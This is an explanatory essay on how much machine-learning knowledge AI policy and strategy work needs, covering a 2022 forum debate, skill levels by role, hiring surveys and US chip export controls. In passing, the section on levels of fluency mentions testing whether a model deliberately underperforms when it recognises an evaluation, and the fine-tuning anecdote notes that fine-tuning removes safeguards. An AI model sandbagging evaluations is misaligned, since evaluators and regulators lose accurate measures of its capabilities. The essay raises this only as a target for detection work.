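# Does technical fluency help in AI policy and strategy work, and is machine learning worth the time to learn?

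## What is the disagreement about?

AI policy work aims to change what governments or companies do about AI, through tasks such as drafting a bill, advising a minister, analysing a regulation or lobbying for an amendment. The AI systems involved are built with machine learning, in which engineers fit a program to large amounts of data instead of writing its rules by hand. Writing regulations for these systems soon raises technical questions. For example, a legislator who wants developers to test their models before release has to say which tests, on which models, and what happens when a model fails. People in the field disagree about how much machine learning someone doing policy work should personally know. Some think several months of technical study are worthwhile for almost anyone heading into AI policy. Others would rather spend those months learning how government works and take technical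 questions to experts.

### The exchange of 2022

Both positions appear in a single comment thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money or careers. On 30 June 2022 Trevor Levin, posting as tlevin (2022), urged early-career readers in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* to spend a few months trying alignment research, the technical work of getting AI systems to do what people want. He estimated that only 100 to 200 people were doing it full-time. Levin was not a technical researcher himself and was planning a career in governance. His staff profile, Coefficient Giving's *Trevor Levin*, lists a degree in social studies, time in Harvard's law and public policy programme, and a summer fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

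Policy was a side argument in the post, but he made it firmly. He wrote that most policy professionals should build "fairly deep" familiarity with technical safety. This would give them a better sense of how and when AI capabilities might develop, and help them tell useful safety research from "fake-useful" research, which looks as if it reduces risk but does not. He thought even people who only planned to gain influence in government needed views on these things, because otherwise they might pursue the wrong positions and not know whom to listen to. He suggested a few months of study, then a few hours a week to keep up.

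Three days later Locke_USA, a commenter with more than three years in policy, objected, mainly because people in policy have many other things to learn. Locke_USA already had more than three times as much relevant reading each week as they had time for. In all their years in policy, they had never met a situation where being able to tell useful from fake-useful safety research themselves would have helped much, and if one came up they would ask a few people they trusted. They guessed that "maybe 25%" of AI policy researchers and practitioners should study the subject seriously, especially those whose policy work concerns safety research itself. They thought everyone else should wait to learn it until it had proved useful in their job.

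Locke_USA described the 25% as a prior they had not thought about very much, so the figure should carry little weight. Their testimony is also limited because, as they acknowledged, their own policy work was not on safety research, where the skill would matter most.

They also thought Levin had the scarcity backwards. By their estimate only about 25 people were doing good applied AI policy work, and they doubted that someone able to do either job should become the 200th alignment researcher rather than the 25th person in applied policy. (They were not confident in this figure either, though they would have distrusted any list longer than 75.)

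Levin conceded much of this within six hours. He edited the post, striking through the old wording, and changed "fairly deep" familiarity to "basic" familiarity. He added that for applied policy research or government influence, the best use of someone's time was very unlikely to include months of technical safety training, especially outside ordinary settings such as college coursework. He did not concede this for strategy research, and he still objected that a policy professional who relies on experts has to judge the experts.

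Part of the disagreement was about where the danger from AI lies. Levin thought policy was very unlikely to permanently stop the development of AI systems as capable as people, so he believed success ultimately depended on researchers solving alignment. Locke_USA replied that a solution would still have to be adopted, and that in nuclear safety decades had passed between having a fix and using it. Locke_USA also thought alignment research was neither necessary nor sufficient to protect against people who use AI to do harm on purpose. Levin repeated an argument he had heard from a policy sceptic at an event, that people at the leading laboratories do not want to die either, so anyone with a provable solution could simply give it to them. Locke_USA objected that this assumed everyone would see the danger clearly and trust that the fix was not sabotage, and that there would be time to talk,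 which an international crisis might not allow. Levin agreed that he had probably relied too heavily on the sceptic's view.

The value of studying machine learning depends partly on how much of AI policy is about alignment. If alignment is all that matters, knowing which alignment research is good is very important in every AI policy job. But if policy also has to address which countries get advanced AI, deliberate misuse, or nuclear deterrence, many people will work for years on problems where they seldom need that knowledge.

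On 27 May 2023 Levin withdrew the post's conclusion. He now thought most early-career readers should try to contribute to AI governance, unless they had exceptional talent for alignment research or were a very strong fit for something else. The next month he joined Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, to work on grants for US AI policy.

He said he withdrew the advice because governance had come to look more tractable than he had thought and alignment research less so. That reason concerns where people should work and leaves open what they should know, so the withdrawal was not a concession to Locke_USA. Two months later, in 2023, he added that even for a governance career, the technical study he had originally advised would still have been a better use of time than basically anything except governance work.

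### Policy, strategy and technical governance

Locke_USA also objected to Levin's treatment of "AI policy/strategy" as one field. Levin had backed his advice with a remark by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, that the ideal strategy researcher would be highly informed about AI and alignment research. Locke_USA pointed out that research to guide a funder's priorities differs from research to guide the US government's decisions, so advice that suits one may not suit the other.

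AI policy work aims at specific rules and decisions. For example, tlevin's September 2025 explainer, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, covers one statute and is useful to people who have to comply with that statute, defend it or copy it.

AI strategy research asks which AI problems and approaches matter most, and its readers are often funders and other researchers. Karnofsky (2022) gives one example in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*: "How hard should we expect the AI alignment problem to be?" Officials don't have to decide this within days, but a funder's whole budget might depend on the answer. Answering it also seems to require a view on the quality of existing alignment research, which is why Levin's advice fits strategy better than policy.

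There is no sharp line between the two. *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, a 2022 overview by Sam Clarke, describes a spectrum that runs from strategy research on high-level goals, through "tactics" research on plans for reaching them, to developing actual policies. Clarke guessed that around 60 people worked in AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects. Locke_USA's figure of 25 is lower partly because it leaves out the more academic strategy work.

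The newer label "technical AI governance" complicates the debate between Levin and Locke_USA. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines it as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. Such work can show where a rule is needed, inform the choice between rules, or provide ways to enforce one. The paper's first example is watermarking, which uses hidden signals to mark text or images as AI-made. Several governments have taken up the idea, but it is unclear whether current methods can do what those governments want.

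A more recent example is *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which sorts and rates mechanisms that could be built into computer chips to check compliance with regulations or treaties. It starts from a survey of existing policy instruments written on the assumption that such controls are feasible.

Reuel and colleagues distinguish this field from alignment research because it does not aim to make AI systems themselves safer. They also sort their open problems by the reader's background. Two of the seven backgrounds are in machine learning, and the others are cybersecurity, cryptography, hardware engineering, software engineering, and mathematics and statistics. In 2022 the argument was about whether policy people should learn alignment research, but someone who wants to know whether a treaty on chips could be verified may need very little of that and a fair amount of hardware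 engineering.

Technical work can also lack policy knowledge. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), which uses the scheme of Reuel and colleagues, finds that tests of AI for diplomatic use have not been validated by people who practice diplomacy.

None of these labels describes a person's training. Barnett and Scher wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) as members of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but the paper is largely strategy. It maps the routes to catastrophe and lists research questions.

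### Four levels of technical fluency

"Knowing machine learning" can mean anything from following a news story to publishing new results, and much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different levels of knowledge. Technical fluency here means being able to follow and use technical material about AI. The four levels below are a working scale, not an established one.

A model evaluation makes a good test case, because technical work and policy now meet most often in evaluations. In July 2024 Levin, by then working on policy in Washington, asked researchers what had changed in technical safety and published their replies as *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed in the last year*. Neel Nanda answered that tests for dangerous capabilities had become a major focus of laboratories and governments, with clearer ways for technical work to feed into governance.

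In a hypothetical case, a developer gives its new model 40 hacking exercises, and the model solves 12 of them, or 30%. The developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 40% or more. It publishes the result and releases the model without the extra safeguards.

Someone with conceptual literacy knows in plain terms how developers train, test and deploy AI systems, and what the main technical words mean. They can explain the result correctly to a minister and ask some good questions, such as who ran the test, who chose the 40% line, and whether customers will get the version the developer tested.

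Reading fluency is the ability to read a machine learning paper or an evaluation report and say what the researchers measured and what they did not. A reader at this level checks the methods section. A 30% success rate on only 40 exercises has a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well) of about 18% to 45%, so the developer cannot rule out that the model's true rate is above the developer's own threshold. If the report also shows that the model had one attempt at each exercise and no software tools, the 30% is a poor guide to what a patient attacker could get the model to do.

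A person with hands-on skill can write code that trains, runs or tests models. They can rerun the exercises with ten attempts and a set of tools to see whether the score passes 40%, rather than guess how the patient attacker would do. They can also check the scoring script for mistakes.

Research skill is the ability to produce new technical results that specialists accept. In this case, it might mean building a test of whether the model deliberately does worse when it recognises an evaluation, and making that test good enough for other evaluators to adopt.

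Levin advised spending those few months working through a reading list, taking an AI course or an alignment curriculum, and writing summaries of existing research. That would bring most people to reading fluency, perhaps with a little hands-on skill. Locke_USA wrote nothing to suggest that policy people can do without conceptual literacy. The two disagreed mostly about the second level, and whether to reach it before starting work.

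### What study costs and what it earns

Opportunity cost, one of three terms from careers advice that recur in the argument, is the value of the best alternative given up. For somebody entering AI policy, the opportunity cost of spending three months on machine learning is mainly the policy knowledge, contacts and experience they would have gained from three months in a legislator's office. It is therefore higher for a person with a good job offer than for a student with a free summer, even if both take the same course.

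Career capital is anything that makes a person more effective or employable later, such as skills, contacts, reputation and credentials. Benjamin Todd, commenting on Levin's post, summarised it as future productivity. A credential, such as a computer science degree, is the part that an employer can recognise quickly.

A person who teaches themselves to read evaluation reports may understand them as well as a graduate does, but have no credential to put on an application. Locke_USA accepted that a graduate degree in computer science can help a policy career, but thought three months of self-study would count for little and might look like an odd gap on a CV.

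### Five claims

The dispute is easier to settle in pieces than whole. It contains at least five claims, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Technical knowledge improves policy. Levin took this more or less as given, and Locke_USA accepted it for perhaps a quarter of the field. Relevant evidence would be rules that worked or failed because of a technical detail, and trials in which officials received technical training.
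2. Policy people need technical knowledge to judge safety research. This depends on how often their jobs call for such a judgement, and on whether a few months of study would let them make it well.
3. Advisers can replace it. Locke_USA relied on this. Levin doubted that a person without the knowledge can tell which advisers to trust.
4. Self-study is cheap. Levin's price was a few months and then a few hours a week. Locke_USA thought the weekly hours unrealistic for people who are succeeding in policy, and others in the thread offered competing estimates of what a year's delay does to a career.
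5. Credentials open doors. Neither of them denied it. They left open how many doors, and whether a degree is worth its price to someone who wants it for that purpose.

A person can consistently accept some of these and reject others. Locke_USA believed the fifth but not the fourth. If the third is true, most policy people may have no reason to take a course even if the first two are also true, because they could draw on the knowledge without learning it themselves. The answers may also depend on the level of fluency. Conceptual literacy could be worth the time to learn for everyone in AI policy, and hands-on skill for very few.

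## Which AI policy jobs need technical knowledge, and how much?

Most AI policy jobs need only conceptual literacy or reading fluency. Hands-on skill is necessary for jobs that involve testing models or specifying exactly how other people should test them. Research skill matters when a policy depends on a tool that nobody has built yet. The table gives the lowest workable level for eight common roles. These levels are judgements based on the tasks, because employers don't use this scale in job adverts. More knowledge would help in all eight roles.

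| Role | Typical tasks | Lowest workable level |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative staffer | Brief a member before a hearing; draft or amend a bill | Conceptual literacy |
| Lawyer or advocate | Draft a liability clause; win legislators' support for a bill | Conceptual literacy |
| Think-tank generalist | Turn an idea into a proposal that names an agency and its powers; brief officials | Reading fluency in the topic of the proposal |
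| Strategy researcher | Estimate how hard a safety problem is; advise a funder on what to support | Reading fluency |
| Chip and compute analyst | Forecast the supply of computing power; advise on which chips an export rule should cover | Reading fluency, in hardware more than machine learning |
| Policy staff at an AI company | Write the conditions for releasing a model; answer officials' questions | Reading fluency |
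| Standards writer | Turn a legal duty to test models into a procedure | Hands-on skill for the test procedure, reading fluency for the rest |
| Evaluator in a government institute | Build and run tests for dangerous capabilities; report the results | Hands-on skill |

### Legislators, lawyers and think tanks

A staffer in the US Congress usually covers several areas of law, of which AI may be only one. *Techies Wanted*, a guide that encourages people with science and engineering backgrounds to enter AI policy, describes the work as keeping a member of Congress informed, developing expertise in those areas and drafting bills. Staffers mostly need to get the basics of AI right, since someone with two days to prepare a member for a hearing will not spend them reading the methods sections of research papers.

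The guide describes a mistake of this sort. An influential policymaker did not know that fine-tuning a model, which means training a finished model a little further, takes only a small fraction of the computing power used to train it originally. Fine-tuning is also an easy way to remove a model's safeguards. After learning how little computing power it takes, the policymaker apparently came to favour restrictions on releasing some models openly. The story is second-hand, so it is weak evidence that technical knowledge changes policy. Still, the missing fact belongs to conceptual literacy, and a colleague could have explained it in five minutes.

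How much technical knowledge a lawyer needs depends on the kind of law they are drafting. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have relied on liability and largely left companies to work out their own safety policies. The drafter of such a law has to define which models and harms it covers, but not how developers should test their models. If a bill requires a particular test, the drafter needs reading fluency or a colleague who has it.

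Think-tank generalists probably need more technical knowledge than the staffers who read their work. According to *Techies Wanted*, policymakers often adopt think tanks' ideas with little modification, so a technical mistake in a proposal may end up in a bill without anyone else catching it. That knowledge can be narrow, though. A generalist writing about model evaluations should be able to read an evaluation report, but needs to know administrative law to write about which agency has the authority to demand one.

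Much of the detail that makes a proposal usable is not technical, so a machine learning course would not help with it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a thread of "spicy takes" on AI policy that getting things done requires being "wildly specific". His example was a "CERN for AI", an international laboratory modelled on the European particle physics centre. He asked how it would get its money, which agency would own it, and who would fund it in the long term.

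### Strategy researchers and chip analysts

80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers it considers high-impact, treats technical skill as optional for research jobs unless the research question is technical. Its *AI policy and strategy research* ranks previous research experience as the most important qualification. Deep subject knowledge also helps, but the subject can be administrative law, economic policy or biosecurity instead of AI.

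That advice covers both policy and strategy research. Strategy researchers who take up Karnofsky's question about alignment have to read alignment papers, but they may not need to run experiments. For this kind of high-level research, *Techies Wanted* ranks the ability to think across disciplines above formal training, but says technical skill helps because some of the work is heavily empirical.

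Chip and compute analysts have to understand chip specifications and supply chains, but could know little about how researchers train a model to follow instructions. *What does it mean to become an expert in AI Hardware?* repeats an 80,000 Hours list of ways hardware experts can help. These include forecasting AI progress, for which hardware is a relatively measurable input, and advising officials on export, import and manufacturing policies for specialised chips.

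The level of technical knowledge these analysts need may also rise. 80,000 Hours' *AI hardware* suggests that the field may at some point need fewer people to come up with governance regimes and more to work out the details of particular policies. A well-read generalist can propose that chips should report their location, but specifying how a chip does so, and what happens when its owner interferes with it, is engineering work.

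### Standards writers, evaluators and company staff

President Biden's executive order on AI told agencies to establish guidelines and best practices for safe AI and to create benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm. *Techies Wanted* points out that it remained unclear what these should contain, even in broad terms. In the US, much of this work falls to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards.

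In the earlier example of a developer testing its model on 40 hacking exercises, a standard would have to state how many attempts the model gets, which software tools it may use, and what counts as a solved exercise. Someone who has never run such a test could easily choose conditions that are impractical or that a developer can meet without learning much about the model. Reading fluency is probably enough to write the rest of the standard, such as the rules on which records the developer must keep.

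Evaluators run the tests themselves. According to *Techies Wanted*, useful skills include programming, machine learning, experience with language models, experimental design and knowledge of a field such as biosecurity, but most jobs would not require all of them. For example, a biologist who writes the questions for a test of bioweapons knowledge might leave the code to a colleague, but someone on the team has to be able to code.

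The UK AI Security Institute was set up to test models, but it also hires many people for other work. Weronika Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, counted the skill tags on three years of AI safety vacancies from the 80,000 Hours job board. Of the institute's 215 vacancies, 33% had a software engineering tag and 39% had a policy tag (a vacancy can have several tags). Of the 171 vacancies at the other public bodies in her data, 20 (12%) had a software engineering tag and about three quarters had a policy tag.

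The tags record only the main skills for each job, so a job without a software tag may still need technical knowledge. The board also lists only jobs that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile. 80,000 Hours says in *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* that the rise in policy jobs after mid-2023 coincided with its decision to rank AI governance as its top career path.

Policy staff at an AI company may write the conditions under which it releases a model, or advise its leaders on risk. *Techies Wanted* says the best candidates have strong technical expertise, which is more than the minimum. Staff in these jobs work alongside engineers and can ask them what a result means, but those engineers may want the release to go ahead, and the guide warns about groupthink. Someone who can read the evaluation report themselves relies less on colleagues with a stake in the result.

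The requirements are different again at ordinary companies, which use AI systems built by others. Their governance staff mainly have to keep that use within the law and company rules. The *AI Governance Profession Report* (2025) from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes newer programmes that hire managers from fields such as privacy. Of the respondents, 23.5% said finding qualified AI professionals was part of their difficulty.

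### Tasks that only technical people can do

Reuel and colleagues distinguish three uses of technical work, which they call identifying, informing and enhancing. These categories help show which work a well-informed reader can do and which needs a specialist.

Their example of identifying where governments might need to act is tracking progress in AI video generation to predict the risk from deepfakes. Specialists make this progress and usually measure it, but a policy researcher with reading fluency can follow the papers and notice the trend.

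Informing concerns the choice between options, such as whether a government should require developers to register their models or only to disclose facts about them, and whether it should set rules in advance or judge cases afterwards. Which option works better can depend on technical details.

In the same thread, Clark described doing a modest version of this work himself. He said he spent 30% of his life turning data points from research papers into graphs, because creating facts and pushing them into the debate was the best way to change policy. He credited his influence to turning up for years and working on the same issues, measurement and monitoring. This is one person's account of his own success, and the 30% is obviously a loose figure. An analyst could make such graphs without ever having trained a model, but would need patience and the ability to read research papers fluently. The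 main technical risk is putting two results on one chart when the researchers measured them differently.

Enhancing covers ways to enforce or comply with a rule. Reuel and colleagues give the example of better ways to evaluate a model with "black-box" access, in which an auditor can send the model inputs and see its outputs but cannot inspect its internal workings. If such methods were reliable, many more outside auditors could check whether a developer had met its safety requirements. A policy specialist can explain why auditors need these methods and find funding for them, but inventing them takes research skill.

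The paper's taxonomy shows how much of this work remains. It is a grid with six "capacities", meaning things that people need to be able to do in order to govern AI:

- Assessment, or evaluating AI systems and their effects on society.
- Access, so that outsiders can study systems and the relevant data without unacceptable costs to privacy.
- Verification of what developers claim about their systems.
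- Security against theft, tampering and unauthorised use.
- Operationalisation, which turns principles and legal requirements into procedures or standards.
- Ecosystem monitoring, or following how the development and use of AI change.

The first four apply separately to four "targets": data, computing power, models and algorithms, and deployment. The open problems in verifying computing power, for example, are confirming where a chip is and what a data centre has been using its chips for. Security includes tamper-resistant hardware and models that keep their safeguards when someone modifies them. Working on these problems takes specialist knowledge.

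Operationalisation, such as writing standards, and monitoring, such as Clark's graphs, are more mixed in how much technical knowledge they need. Lawyers and policy analysts can contribute to both, but they will need technical colleagues for parts of the work.

Reuel and colleagues warn that many of the tools they discuss are speculative, and they don't claim that anyone can build them. This matters for less technical jobs too. Inventing a way to verify a chip's location takes research skill, but a think-tank generalist needs only reading fluency to find out that a proposal depends on a method nobody has demonstrated. Reuel and colleagues also leave out most of what a legislative staffer or an advocate does, and they accept that many governance problems may depend mainly on non-technical solutions, such as giving the countries that AI affects a proper role in international decisions.

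### How high is the bar?

*Technical governance*, a 2026 career review from 80,000 Hours, includes programming, especially for machine learning, among the skills people will want for "pretty much any technical governance role". They should also be able to follow research papers. But the review describes the expertise needed for many roles as "lower than people often assume".

This is partly because the review covers very different jobs. One person might build evaluations at an auditing organisation, while another explains to a senator's staffer why model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are hard to secure. 80,000 Hours says people with substantial skills in other relevant areas can do some technical governance jobs with much less technical depth. It also warns that some jobs involve more talking and writing about technology than building it.

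The review is mainly for people who already have a technical background and may think that only leading researchers are qualified. According to the review, even a fairly modest credential, such as a bachelor's degree in computer science, is often highly valued in Washington. This is little reassurance for a politics graduate, who starts well below that level.

For policy jobs in government or in less technical organisations, 80,000 Hours considers political and bureaucratic skills as important as knowledge of the subject. Its *AI policy in the US government* gives similar advice for federal jobs, where it says political and relationship-building skills matter as much as subject knowledge. *Techies Wanted*, however, claims that most of the roles it covers need neither an extensive political background nor unusually good social skills, and that congressional staffers need social and political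 skills that are at least "adequate".

These sources all have some reason to encourage applicants. 80,000 Hours advises people into these careers, and its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker Levin joined. 80,000 Hours also recommends Coefficient Giving in its review, so its reassurance about technical expertise deserves some suspicion. Its emphasis on political skill seems more credible, because that emphasis makes the jobs less inviting to the technical readers 80,000 Hours is trying to attract.

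### The argument for reading only a little

Jamie B, a former machine learning engineer and briefly a researcher, thinks people do not really need a technical background for AI governance. In an undated forum post written while trying to move into governance, Jamie B lists things that are more useful to know, including how AI companies train, test and deploy their systems, how their engineers think, and where those engineers get their news. An online machine learning course teaches none of this. Jamie B suggests befriending a few engineers and asking about their work or, with more effort, taking a job at an AI company.

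Jamie B thinks policy people should read a little "below the surface" of technical ideas. For watermarking, that means reading a few papers, enough to understand the idea and to learn that no method had yet proved reliable. People get into trouble when they propose watermarking without knowing what the methods are or how well they work. Jamie B had never tried to watermark anything and did not think that mattered.

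The post is explicitly a quick take and gives little supporting argument. It is most convincing for staffers and advocates, and the fine-tuning anecdote supports it, since that policymaker lacked a simple fact rather than a skill. It clearly does not apply to evaluators, who need more than an understanding of how engineers think to get a test to run.

Jamie B may be right about how much knowledge the job requires but, given their background, too optimistic about how easily other people can get it. Anyone who can read a few watermarking papers and judge how reliable the methods are already has reading fluency in that topic. A former engineer can do this in an afternoon and may not notice how much earlier training it draws on. Somebody who has never seen a results table might need several weeks of preparation first.

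### What employers say they lack

Recent surveys suggest that AI governance organisations find policy experience at least as hard to hire for as technical knowledge. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd heard from 38 people who run organisations working to make advanced AI go well. People with policy experience were among the hardest to find, along with potential chiefs of staff, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the field.

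Several respondents also said that a short course or a fellowship could give people enough AI knowledge to be hired outside technical research, if they were talented or had one to three years' experience in a relevant skill. They most often mentioned courses by BlueDot, a training organisation. One of its governance courses takes six full days, far less than the few months Levin originally recommended. However, 80,000 Hours did not publish how many respondents held this view or which jobs they had in mind, and people who know enough to get hired may not know enough to do the job well.

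MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, reached a similar conclusion from 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The main gap for governance roles was policy knowledge combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials make policy. The interviewees thought people had to learn much of this on the job because reading alone could not teach it.

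Technical knowledge can still matter in those jobs. MATS and its peers mostly attract technical applicants, so employers choosing from that pool will notice the lack of government experience. A congressional office full of law and politics graduates might well notice a lack of technical knowledge instead. 80,000 Hours describes people with quantitative backgrounds as "badly undersupplied" in governance and policy. The two shortages are compatible if employers lack people with both technical knowledge and government experience.

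*The US AI policy landscape*, another 80,000 Hours guide, advises people early in their careers against specialising narrowly in AI at the expense of contacts, credentials and general policy skills. This is close to Locke_USA's position, although the guide objects to specialisation only when it displaces those things.

The evidence on all of this is thin. MATS interviewed fewer people about governance than about technical research. Zurek reviewed the published material again in spring 2026 and reports in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that there is "close to zero information" in public about what policy and governance organisations need. The most comprehensive post she found was from 2023. At that time, think tanks, non-profits and AI companies wanted researchers who could develop their own research agenda, and some company teams wanted people to help put policies into practice.

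Zurek has seen newer, unpublished data that point to a need for people who combine technical understanding with policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators. She cautions that her review relies heavily on a few prolific sources, particularly MATS and grantmakers at Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving funds both MATS and 80,000 Hours, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent organisations would be.

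## When has a technical detail decided whether an AI rule worked?

Levin assumes that technical knowledge improves policy, and one way to check this is to look at actual rules. Three kinds are documented well enough: US export controls on AI chips, legal thresholds for the amount of computing used to train a model, and requirements to watermark AI output.

A rule can fall short because its drafters missed something a specialist would have told them, because they knowingly accepted a weakness to get agreement, or because the rule was good but nobody enforced it. More technical study helps only in the first case.

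### The chip that fell below the line

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required exporters to get a licence for a chip that both scored 4,800 or more for calculating speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800.

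It made sense to look at the links between chips because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly pass results to each other, and slow links leave them idle. The condition probably also helped keep video game chips out of the rule, since they calculate quickly but don't need fast links.

However, the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could escape it by lowering a chip's score or its link speed. Nvidia's A100 chip scored 4,992 and had links of 600 gigabytes per second. A month after the rule came out, Reuters reported in *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) that Chinese sellers were advertising a new Nvidia chip, the A800. A Chinese distributor's specifications, included in FXEmpire's copy of the story, listed the A800's links at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia said the chip had gone into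 production in the third quarter, so it needed a few weeks at most to adapt. It also made a similar version of its newer H100, the H800. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) noted that these Chinese versions had slower links but the same peak processing performance.

The slower links evidently did not prevent serious work. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it trained the model on 2,048 H800s. The restriction still made extra work for its engineers, who put a lot of effort into reducing the traffic between chips.

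The Bureau of Industry and Security changed the measure a year after the first rule. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that the Bureau had learned of additional chips with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. The new version removed link speed as a criterion (National Law Review, 2023). Any chip designed for data centres now needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more, which brought the A800 and H800 under the rule.

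The Bureau also anticipated that companies could get around the rule by buying many smaller chips instead of a few big ones, so it added "performance density", which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The rule put any data centre chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 in the most restricted group. Suppose a manufacturer cuts an A100 in half, producing a chip with a score of 2,496 and an area of 400 square millimetres. Its score is well below 4,800, but its density is 6.24, so it falls in the most restricted group.

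### Who could have caught it?

If the Bureau had asked a chip engineer to get round the 2022 rule, the engineer would probably have thought within minutes of slowing the links. The Bureau did have such people to ask, and it says it consulted its technical advisory committees before issuing the rule, but that national security required it to act quickly. It expected some unintended effects, so it published an interim rule and asked for comments. Afterwards it worked "extensively" with the committees on new thresholds.

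The documents do not show whether anyone on the committees raised the problem. The Bureau may have seen the gap and accepted it to avoid interfering too much with American companies' trade. But in 2023 the Bureau said it had "learned" how capable the other chips were, which suggests a mistake. If it was one, the cause may have been haste more than ignorance.

Only some of the missing knowledge was about machine learning, namely that training depends on links between chips and roughly how much a one-third cut would hurt it. The rest was about chip design and export law. One commenter on the 2022 rule complained that only a few people, with expertise in both export regulations and semiconductors, could fully understand it. The Bureau disagreed, but it simplified the text and admitted that its instructions for calculating the score had not been clear enough to produce consistent answers. A months-long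 machine learning course would not have taught a policy researcher to spot either problem.

### The next chip, and a different blind spot

Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, to comply with the 2023 rule. The table compares it with the other chips, using Nvidia's published specifications and the Bureau's formula for the score.

| Chip | Score | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Treatment for sales to China |
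|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | Caught by the 2022 rule |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | Outside the 2022 rule, caught by the 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Outside the 2023 thresholds, but needed a licence from April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Caught by the 2023 rule; case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

The 2023 rule had a second, less restricted group for chips with a score of at least 2,400, or at least 1,600 if their density was 3.2 or higher. The H20 fell outside this group because its score was just under 2,400 and its density was about 2.9. Its low score meant it was weak for training, but it had twice the A100's memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from its own memory. Bandwidth matters a lot when people use a finished model, because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory to produce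 each word, and it often spends more time fetching than calculating.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China its H20 chip or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link bandwidth. Nvidia disclosed this in a regulatory filing and expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. The government allowed sales again that summer.

The relevant knowledge here was closer to machine learning, because it concerned how much computing developers would use to run models rather than train them. But that would have been difficult to predict in October 2023. "Reasoning" models, which produce long chains of working before they answer, arrived about a year later and made the computing used to run models much more important.

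### When the figures were right and politics decided

The rule on the H200 shows that a good technical specification may settle little. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the US would allow sales of this chip to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security put the policy into effect five weeks later in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would consider licence applications case by case, instead of presuming they should refuse them, for chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

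By then the Bureau was measuring the two things that matter most for training and running models. The rule required an independent American laboratory to check the chips' specifications before export, and it limited shipments to China to half the number shipped to US customers. The drafters seem to have understood what the H200, which has more than three times the score that triggers a licence, could do, but the President had already decided to allow its sale.

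Eastland and Ford report in Bloomberg's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that the decision followed intense lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. The official reason, given by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), was that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". People who understand chips well can disagree about that, because it depends on how China would respond and how much its military would gain. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say the head of the Bureau pressed staff to approve sales faster.

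Politics in Beijing then mattered as much as politics in Washington. By May 2026 the US had approved the sale of 272,000 chips to four Chinese companies, according to Eastland and Ford. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible. China was restricting imports to encourage companies to buy domestic chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting repeated in *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026).

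Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, but on 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company gave no reason. The technical thresholds had not changed since January.

### A gap in trade law

For years, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could often rent one in another country. The Bureau's guidance said that the export rules did not cover providing computing power, because the provider does not ship anything to the user. That reasoning depends on the legal meaning of "export", which a machine learning engineer would have no particular reason to know.

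The Bureau knew about the gap. In its 2023 rule, it mentioned reports that Chinese companies were using data centres abroad and asked cloud providers to comment on possible regulations. It also supported a bill to clarify its authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), but it eventually acted without a new statute. The three-year delay therefore came partly from unclear legal authority, not from a technical error. The final rule also had trouble inside the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement between agencies.

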